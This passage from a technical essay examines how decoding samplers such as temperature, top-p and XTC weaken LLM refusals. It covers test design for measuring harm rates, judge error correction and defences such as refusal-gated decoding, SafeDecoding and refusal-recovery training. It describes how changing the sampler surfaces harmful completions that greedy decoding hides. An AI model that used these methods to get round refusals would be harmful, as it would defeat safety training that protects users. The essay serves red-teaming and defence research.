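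The correction also becomes unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, the formula divides by 0.2, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both rates, and a method for dividing the human labels between harmful and harmless responses.

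When harm is rare, estimating even a fairly good judge's false positive rate (FPR) precisely enough takes many human labels. If the judge flags six of 200 responses that people labeled harmless, the estimated FPR is 3%, but the true FPR could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 6.4%. With a measured harm rate of 4.7%, the true harm rate could then be anywhere from zero to almost 4%.

It is usually more efficient for people to check the flagged responses themselves. Take 10,000 responses with a true harm rate of 2% and the judge from the first example. The judge flags 474, of which 180 are harmful. If people check all 474, they establish that at least 1.8% of the responses are harmful. They also label a random 500 of the 9,526 that the judge passed, to estimate what it missed. One harmful response among these would add about 0.2 points, for a total of 2.0%. The total is

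(share flagged × harmful share of those) + (share passed × harmful share of those)

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses only the first half of this sum, scaling the reported rate by the fraction of flagged responses that people confirm. That removes false alarms but leaves out missed failures. The second half is hard to estimate precisely, because finding one harmful response in a sample of 500 passed responses is compatible with a true share of up to about 1.1%. Most passed responses are plain refusals, so a tester can improve the estimate by labeling non-refusals at a higher rate and weighting the results accordingly.

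### Four labels instead of two

A judge that has only "safe" and "harmful" to choose from must put garbled text somewhere, and so must one that has only "refusal" and "compliance". Four labels avoid this: refusal, incoherent, coherent but harmless, and harmful. The third covers responses that misunderstand the request, change the subject or give only general information. In this invented example, two samplers reduce refusals by the same amount:

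| Sampler | Refusal | Incoherent | Coherent but harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 93% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Sampler that garbles text | 83% | 11% | 4% | 2% |
| Sampler that weakens refusals | 83% | 1% | 10% | 6% |

If a test counted every response except a refusal as a failure, the last two samplers would both score 17%, although only one of them triples the harm. Howard and colleagues avoid this problem by counting coherent non-refusals separately.

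The judge should check for harmful content before applying any other label, so that usable instructions surrounded by nonsense still count as harmful. A response that starts with "Sure" and ends by declining is a refusal, unless it gives the harmful content before declining.

Testers also need to decide whether a response must be correct to count as harmful. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. They used a five-point scale on which partial compliance with caveats was enough to count as harmful. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model complies. But a model may make more factual errors as the temperature rises, so it could comply more often while giving fewer instructions that work. Where raters have the expertise, they can record correctness separately.

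Incoherence can also lower the measured harm rate. If a model responds harmfully 2% of the time and a sampler turns a random half of its responses into nonsense, the harm rate drops to 1%, but the rate among coherent responses is still 2%. Reporting both rates shows that the model hasn't become better at refusing.

### Samplers in current safety tests

Recent safety papers have no standard practice for choosing or reporting samplers. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could and used the providers' default settings for commercial models that don't allow this. Li and colleagues ran 32 open models at their developers' suggested settings. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 520 AdvBench requests to measure how fine-tuning affects safety. The main text names the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its five-point scale, but not the sampler.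 Howard and colleagues point out that the benchmarks JailbreakBench, XSTest and WildJailbreak don't prescribe a decoding procedure that would keep refusals stable as the temperature changes.

Developers' default sampling settings can differ enough to change a safety result. Li and colleagues list three of these defaults, and the table applies them to the earlier example, in which the probabilities are 55% for "I", 30% for "Sorry", 12% for "Sure" and 3% for one other token. The table assumes that temperature is applied before truncation.

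| Model whose default settings are used | Settings | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking | T = 0.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.95 | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | T = 0.7, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | T = 1.1, top-p 0.95 | 13.7% |

Every row uses the same next-token distribution, so the sampler causes all the differences. In these rows, "Sure" is most probable at the highest temperature. Top-p at 0.8 removes it altogether, so its probability is lower there than at the lowest temperature.

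Testing each model at its default settings makes sense if people will use it that way. But the resulting ranking reflects both the models and their samplers, so it can't show which developer's safety training works best. Testing every model at *T* = 0 removes the differences between samplers but shows little about the less likely responses that users will sometimes receive. Running both tests would help separate the effects of the model and the sampler.

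### A test of head exclusion on harmful requests

The missing experiment is a direct comparison of XTC with other samplers on harmful requests. Weidmann and colleagues have already compared XTC with plain *T* = 1 on creative prompts, and a safety test could extend this design with 200 harmful prompts and six samplers:

| Sampler | Settings | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | T = 0 | 1, in two runs |
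| Ordinary sampling | T = 1 | 50 |
| XTC | T = 1, ρ = 0.5, τ = 0.1 | 50 |
| Matched temperature | T set to match XTC's diversity | 50 |
| Min-p | T = 1, min-p 0.05 | 50 |
| Min-p with XTC | T = 1, min-p 0.05, then XTC as above | 50 |

This comes to 50,000 sampled responses per model. Everything else stays the same, including the system prompt and a length limit high enough for complete answers. The second greedy run measures how much results vary when the sampler doesn't change. Setting ρ below 1 keeps every opening possible under XTC.

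Comparing against a temperature matched for diversity shows whether head exclusion has an effect beyond making sampling more varied. The tester should find that temperature using separate harmless prompts. Refusals resemble each other more than answers do, so on harmful prompts any sampler that weakened refusals would also look more diverse, and matching diversity there would partly match the harm rates too. Distinct-2 is a workable measure for the match. Embedding distance is less suitable because XTC barely changes it at moderate settings, so matching on it could give a temperature close to 1 and make the comparison pointless.

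The harmless half of the test needs another 200 prompts that superficially resemble the harmful ones, with perhaps ten responses per sampler. These prompts reveal excessive refusals and nonsense. They also make it easy to check the judge for false alarms, since nearly every response to them that it labels harmful is one. People still need to check responses to the harmful prompts, because most responses to harmless prompts are answers and the judge may make different mistakes on refusals.

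The software should log every position at which XTC could act, the eligible tokens and their probabilities, and whether XTC intervened. At the first token, all 50 responses to a prompt start from the same distribution, so XTC can act on all of them or none. If it can act and ρ = 0.5, it intervenes in about half, chosen at random. Comparing the harm rates of the two halves is then a small randomised experiment on the effect of changing the opening word. Researchers can also use the log to discount trivial interventions, such as swapping one style of apostrophe for another.

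People then check the judge's labels without knowing which sampler produced a response or how the judge labelled it. With the error rates in the earlier example, checking every flagged response and 500 unflagged ones would take nearly 1,000 labels per sampler, or about 4,900 in total. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected more labels than that, and its procedure for hired labellers is worth copying. They had to pass a ten-example quiz, and the researchers reviewed 90 of their assignments, agreeing with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels. At least two people should label a share of the responses, because human raters also disagree. In Weidmann and colleagues' test, Fleiss' κ was 0.58 for creativity and 0.44 for quality.

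Before running the test, the researchers should name one main comparison, such as the one-shot harm rates of XTC and ordinary sampling at *T* = 1. Otherwise, with six samplers, two kinds of harm rate and four labels, they could make many comparisons and find a difference by chance.

### Confidence limits

If none of 50 responses to a prompt is harmful, the true probability of a harmful response could still be as high as 5.8%. At that probability, *p*, 50 harmless responses in a row would happen only 5% of the time, since (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05. A prompt that fails under XTC but not in 50 ordinary samples may therefore also fail fairly often under ordinary sampling.

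The precision of the overall harm rate usually depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of responses. Suppose a test collects 50 responses to each of 200 prompts, and 20 of the prompts always fail while the others never do, so the harm rate is 10%. Treating all 10,000 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.3 points, but 50 responses to a prompt that always fails provide no more information about other prompts than one would. The correct standard error for the harm rate on harmful requests of this kind is about 2.1 points, seven times as large.

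A bootstrap that resamples prompts accounts for this. The tester draws 200 prompts at random from the 200 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each prompt under every sampler. The tester then calculates the difference in harm rate between two samplers, repeats this 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences. Because each draw uses the same prompts for both samplers, variation in how dangerous the prompts are largely cancels out.

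*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes judge error in a similar calculation. The study used a model as the judge to find pairs of similar comments in reviews of scientific papers. Each of 10,000 rounds resampled whole papers, redrew the judge's error rates to reflect the limited number of human labels, and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. A red team could do the same with prompts in place of papers and separate error rates for each sampler. If people check the flagged responses directly, the red team would resample the results of those checks instead.

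Weidmann and colleagues' 100 creative prompts were variations on 33 base prompts, and safety benchmarks often contain several versions of one request. When prompts are related like this, the tester should resample each group as a whole, because a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on the others.

The design would detect a moderate effect. If XTC raised the probability of a harmful response from 10% to 40% on one prompt in ten and had no effect on the rest, the overall rate would rise by 3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.7 to 4.3. If it did so on only one prompt in fifty, the interval would extend to about zero, and the researchers would have to look at individual prompts and sample them again.

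The bootstrap fails if a sampler produces no harmful responses, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. For the 200 prompts in the test, finding no harmful responses in 10,000 puts the average probability of harm below about 0.03%. The bound for new prompts is much weaker, because even if 1.5% of similar requests produced harm every time, a random sample of 200 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

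### Which results would show hidden harm

The test would reveal harm that greedy decoding hides if people confirmed harmful responses to prompts that the model had refused in both greedy runs. Given the results of earlier tests, ordinary sampling at *T* = 1 would probably reveal some of this harm. XTC would be useful here only if it revealed harm that ordinary sampling missed.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
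|---|---|
| More confirmed harm with XTC than with either T = 1 or the matched temperature | Head exclusion weakens refusals by more than its effect on diversity would suggest |
| Similar increases with XTC and the matched temperature | More varied sampling raises the harm rate, however the tester achieves it |
| More harm with XTC alone, but not when min-p runs first | The extra harm depends on unlikely tokens that truncation removes |
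| The judge flags more responses with XTC, but people confirm no more harm | The sampler has increased the judge's false alarms |
| Fewer refusals with XTC, but no more confirmed harm | The model is less consistent or less coherent, but no more harmful |
| No change, and XTC rarely intervened in refusals | The model was too certain of its refusals for XTC to act |
| No change, although XTC often replaced refusal openings | The refusals survive a change of opening at these settings |

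Claiming that two harm rates are "similar", or that there was "no change", requires a narrow interval around the difference. For example, a difference of 1 point between XTC and the matched temperature, with an interval from −4 to +6, would not settle whether their harm rates are similar.

If XTC raised the at-least-one rate but left the one-shot rate unchanged, failures would be spread across more prompts but no more common overall. This would matter mainly to users who repeat their requests.

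If XTC makes the model incoherent on the harmless prompts as well, few people would use it at that setting. Any extra harm measured there would then be more relevant to using XTC to search for failures than to ordinary use.

### What a report must state

Larsen's paper is a good model for reporting. It lists the software versions, graphics processor, batch size, temperatures, seeds, length limit and chat template, says that top-p, top-k and the system prompt were off, and gives the judge's instructions and temperature. To make a harm rate reproducible, a report needs to state:

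- the exact model version, its numerical precision, the system prompt and chat template, and whether the model reasoned before answering
- every part of the sampler, with its settings and order, including defaults that were left on and any tokens that XTC was not allowed to remove
- the software, hardware, batch size, random seeds and length limit
- the prompts, or how to obtain them, and how the testers chose them
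- the number of responses per prompt, and whether the harm rate is one-shot or at-least-one
- the judge's version, instructions and temperature, how it treated partial and incoherent responses, and its error rates under each sampler
- the confidence interval and the unit of resampling
- the number of responses with each label for every prompt and sampler, so that others can calculate a different rate from the same data

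## Making refusals less dependent on the sampler

A harm rate that depends on the sampler is a practical problem only if someone can change the sampler, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can. Text-generation-webui, where p-e-w first proposed XTC, and llama.cpp both include XTC and let users choose any temperature, threshold and sampler order. Users can also remove any safeguard that runs during decoding, because it is ordinary code outside the model.

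On a hosted service, the provider runs the sampler and decides which settings users can change. Hajra and colleagues write that closed models generally let users raise the temperature or loosen top-k and top-p, but Chen and colleagues had to use default settings for some commercial models. Testers need to check which settings the service allows for the exact model they are testing, and record them with the date. Applying XTC requires the probabilities of the likely tokens at every position, so a user who receives only finished text can't use it.

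A provider can cap the temperature. For the seven models that Howard and colleagues tested, a cap at *T* = 1 would have prevented more than half of the average loss, at *T* = 2, of refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding. However, writers who want more varied text could no longer use higher temperatures. Using greedy decoding for every request would remove nearly all the variation, for harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

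### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues propose refusal-gated decoding (RGD), which uses greedy decoding only where it produces a refusal. RGD starts each response greedily and, after each token, compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. If the first token is "I", RGD continues, because several openings on the list start this way. If the text becomes "I cannot", which is a complete opening on the list, RGD finishes the greedy response and returns it. If the text instead becomes "I think", and no opening on the list starts that way, RGD discards both tokens and samples a new response from the original prompt.

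The discarded tokens don't influence the new response, so its distribution is exactly the same as under ordinary sampling. The software also reuses its computations for the prompt instead of processing the prompt again.

The list combines standard refusal phrases with openings learned from each model's own refusals. Howard and colleagues kept a learned opening only if at least 98% of the training responses that began with it were refusals. The number of openings this added ranged from 2 for Qwen2.5-7B to 20 for Gemma-4-E2B.

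At *T* = 2, RGD raised the average share of greedy refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%, above the 96.8% kept under ordinary sampling at *T* = 1. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses fell from 14.5–38.2% across models to 1.5–11.9%. For every model, this was below the rate under ordinary sampling at *T* = 1.

RGD adds little latency because most answers diverge from the refusal list almost immediately. On prompts that the models didn't refuse, it generated an average of 1.4 to 3.1 extra tokens and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time across the three temperatures. Generating a full greedy response before sampling almost doubled the response time and kept no more refusals than RGD. The tests limited responses to 128 tokens, so the percentage increase should be lower for longer answers.

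A faster version uses a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the model will refuse. When the classifier is confident, this version skips the comparison with the list. It added at most 0.5% to the median response time, but for six of the seven models that figure excludes the time needed to read the state and run the classifier. For Llama-3.1-8B, the timing included both, and the increase was 0.2%.

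### Which failures remain

RGD protects only prompts that the model refuses under greedy decoding. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts greedily, 4% of its responses to those prompts at *T* = 1 were harmful, compared with 60% for the other 10. A perfect version of RGD would remove the 4% and leave the 60% unchanged:

| Decoding | One-shot harm rate | At least one harmful response in ten |
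|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10% | 10% |
| Sampling at T = 1 | 9.6% | 40% |
| Sampling at T = 1 with perfect RGD | 6% | 10% |

The last column assumes equal probabilities within each group and independent responses. RGD helps most against a user who repeats the same request, because the model gives the same refusal every time. A user who rewords the request can still find a version that the model answers under greedy decoding, and RGD then has no refusal to preserve.

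The real method also misses refusals with unusual openings. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals but only 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Most of the Qwen2.5-7B refusals it missed began by deflecting the request, for example by describing the assistant's purpose. Sampling often produced another refusal anyway, so Qwen2.5-7B lost only 4.3% of its refusals under RGD, compared with about 9% under ordinary sampling. Llama-3.1-8B's losses fell from about 8% to 1.1%. RGD therefore works best on models that refuse in stock phrases. A model trained to decline in more varied language would need a longer list of openings, and some polite openings can't be listed because they also begin helpful answers.

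The labels behind these results are reasonably reliable but probably overcount refusals. Three of the researchers checked 50 responses by hand, half of which the judges had labelled as refusals. The human majority agreed with the judges on 45. In the other five cases, the judges had labelled the response a refusal and the human majority had not. Some of the refusals that RGD kept may therefore have been partial answers, though the same judges also labelled the ordinary samples.

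Nobody appears to have published a test of RGD with XTC. Whether RGD keeps a refusal depends only on greedy decoding, so XTC shouldn't change the outcome if the software applies XTC only after RGD has released a prompt. If XTC also altered the first greedy tokens, it could remove the openings that RGD checks for.

### More refusals of harmless requests

RGD keeps mistaken refusals as well as correct ones. At *T* = 2, the share of harmless prompts answered was 0.6 to 8.1 percentage points lower with RGD than with ordinary sampling. The largest drop was for Gemma-4-E4B on JailbreakBench, from 76.6% to 68.5%, which is below the 71.0% answered under greedy decoding. RGD can answer fewer harmless prompts than greedy decoding because it keeps every greedy refusal it recognises, while sampling adds new refusals on the prompts RGD releases.

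An alternative is to screen prompts with a separate classifier. Howard and colleagues also tested Shieldstral this way, using greedy decoding for the prompts it flagged and ordinary sampling for the rest. The main drawback is reduced diversity. Of the JailbreakBench prompts that the models didn't refuse, only 47% to 60% still received ordinary sampling across the seven models, compared with at least 98% under RGD. Many harmless JailbreakBench prompts resemble harmful ones, so a classifier that looks for dangerous topics flags requests that the model would have answered.

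SafeDecoding, an earlier method from Xu and colleagues, changes the probabilities themselves. They fine-tune a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. For the first two tokens of each response, SafeDecoding considers only tokens that rank highly in both models and gives each one the score

*p*(*v*) + α [*p*′(*v*) − *p*(*v*)]

where *p* comes from the original model and *p*′ from the copy. It then rescales the scores so that they add up to one. Xu and colleagues set α to 3, which exaggerates the difference between the models. If "Sure" falls from 50% in the original to 40% in the copy, and "Sorry" rises from 10% to 20%, their scores are 0.2 and 0.4. "Sorry" becomes twice as likely as "Sure", although both models prefer "Sure".

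On Vicuna-7B, SafeDecoding reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 100% to 4%. It increased the time per token by 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2. But these results used greedy decoding after the first two tokens. When Xu and colleagues loosened top-p, the attack success rate rose because the suppressed tokens could return. In 31 of 250 responses, the model declined and then complied, which an intervention on the first two tokens can't prevent.

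Howard and colleagues later compared SafeDecoding with RGD on Llama-3.1-8B at *T* = 2. The table also includes greedy decoding, ordinary sampling and Shieldstral. JBB stands for JailbreakBench and WJB for WildJailbreak.

| Method | Harmful refused, JBB | Harmful refused, WJB | Harmless answered, JBB | Harmless answered, WJB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 92.0% | 73.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% |
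| Ordinary sampling | 86.3% | 71.9% | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| RGD | 92.3% | 75.7% | 86.4% | 91.9% |
| Shieldstral | 92.3% | 73.7% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| SafeDecoding | 99.7% | 93.4% | 33.9% | 70.9% |

SafeDecoding refused many harmful requests that the model would otherwise have answered, which RGD by design can't do. It also left about two-thirds of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts unanswered, far too many for a general assistant. This may be partly because the researchers paired Llama 3.1 with a safety copy built for Llama 3. SafeDecoding also needs a second model in memory. On prompts that the original model didn't refuse, it added 4.0% to the median response time, compared with 2.3% for RGD.

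Another later test suggests that SafeDecoding weakens instruction following more in some models than in others. Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, measured this effect on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following scored out of ten. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 6.56 to 5.80, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's stayed at 7.01. Xu and colleagues had reported drops of only 1% on Vicuna and 5% on Llama 2. A provider would therefore need to measure over-refusal again for each model.

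RGD seems the best of these options for a provider that wants varied answers to harmless requests. Shieldstral refuses fewer harmless requests, so it may suit a service where avoiding wrong refusals matters more than giving varied answers to sensitive questions.

### Training on varied failures

Unlike safeguards in the decoding software, training can help when someone else runs the weights, because its effects remain when the sampler changes. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed training the model on responses drawn under many decoding settings, so that the training data would include failures that the default sampler rarely produces. On Llama 2 7B Chat, this reduced the success rate of their attack from 95% to 69%.

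The improvement may be larger than those figures suggest, because both measure the share of prompts with at least one harmful response. If each prompt received 392 independent responses, all equally likely to be harmful, the chance of harm per response fell from about 0.76% to 0.30%. A persistent user would still get a harmful response to most of the prompts, but each response would be less than half as likely to be harmful.

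Hajra and colleagues tested whether more varied harmful responses make better training data. They collected harmful responses with three methods, generating 64 complete responses per prompt with each. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model on each set, with the harmful responses as negative examples and the model's own refusals as positive ones. To test each copy, they generated 64 independent responses per prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one harmful response.

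| Source of the harmful training examples | Failure rate after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Independent sampling | 36% |
| PDPS, their diverse search | 24% |

According to the abstract, PDPS achieved "33% and 41% greater reductions" than independent sampling and diverse beam search. Those percentages actually compare the final failure rates, since the 24% rate for PDPS is 33% lower than the 36% for independent sampling and about 41% lower than the 41% for diverse beam search. The reductions themselves were 51 percentage points for PDPS, 39 for independent sampling and 34 for diverse beam search, so the PDPS reduction was 31% and 50% greater than the other two.

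Training on any of the three sets of failures helped, but it is less certain that variety explains PDPS's advantage. In the main experiments, PDPS also found failures on more prompts, and it usually found more harmful responses per prompt than independent sampling. The copy trained on its failures may have seen more examples or covered more requests. Giving each method the same number of harmful responses to the same prompts would test whether variety itself makes a difference.

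The 12-point advantage over independent sampling is also uncertain. If the test used 100 prompts, as each benchmark did in the main experiments, the margin of error would be about 13 points, though comparing results prompt by prompt could narrow it. The account of the experiment includes one failure rate per training set and no results on harmless requests. A model can reach a low failure rate by refusing almost everything, so a developer would need to measure over-refusal and variety before adopting this training. Collecting failures and retraining takes computation, but the trained model would need more computation at run time only if its refusals were longer or more frequent.

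### Training models to return to refusing

Another kind of training teaches a model to refuse even after the sampler has picked a complying opening. Qi and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a harmful answer and trained it to continue with a refusal. Fang and colleagues use this method to train a copy of each model they protect. Their data include 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. The model learns to refuse from the start half the time, and after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. The rest of the data are ordinary answers to harmless requests, which carry 80% of the weight to keep the model useful.

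When Fang and colleagues started responses with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct continued harmfully 81.5% of the time, and the trained copy did so 0.6% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rates were 68.5% and 0.6%.

The full system, SafeThinker, adds a classifier. It refuses prompts that look clearly harmful and sends harmless-looking ones to the trained copy. For uncertain prompts, it compares the two models' probabilities at each token and lets the copy choose the token when they differ too much. The full system did slightly worse than the copy alone on the ten-token test, at 3.3%, but better on several other attacks. For example, an attack that hides the request in nested stories succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy and never against the full system. On MT-Bench, the full system scored 6.39, compared with 6.56 for the original model and 5.80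 for SafeDecoding.

These tests supply a harmful opening instead of changing the sampler, but the two problems are closely related. If XTC picks "Sure", the model has to recover from one complying token, which should be easier than recovering from ten. However, the sampler also acts on later tokens and could interfere with the recovery. Beyer and colleagues' results are more direct evidence. Of the four models they tested, only the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues had trained in this way had an at-least-one rate that didn't rise between *T* = 0.7 and *T* = 1. Beyer and colleagues didn't test the same Llama 2 without this training, so the result doesn't show how much the training helped.

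Someone who has the weights can also undo the training by fine-tuning the model again, and Fraser and colleagues studied how even harmless training data can weaken refusals. But fine-tuning takes more effort than changing a sampler setting, so training is still the better protection for an open model. A provider can use both, since RGD would keep the greedy refusals that training produces. When testing an open model, a red team should turn off any safeguards in the decoding software, because other people can do the same. For a hosted model, the red team should test the service as users receive it, at the most permissive settings users can choose.
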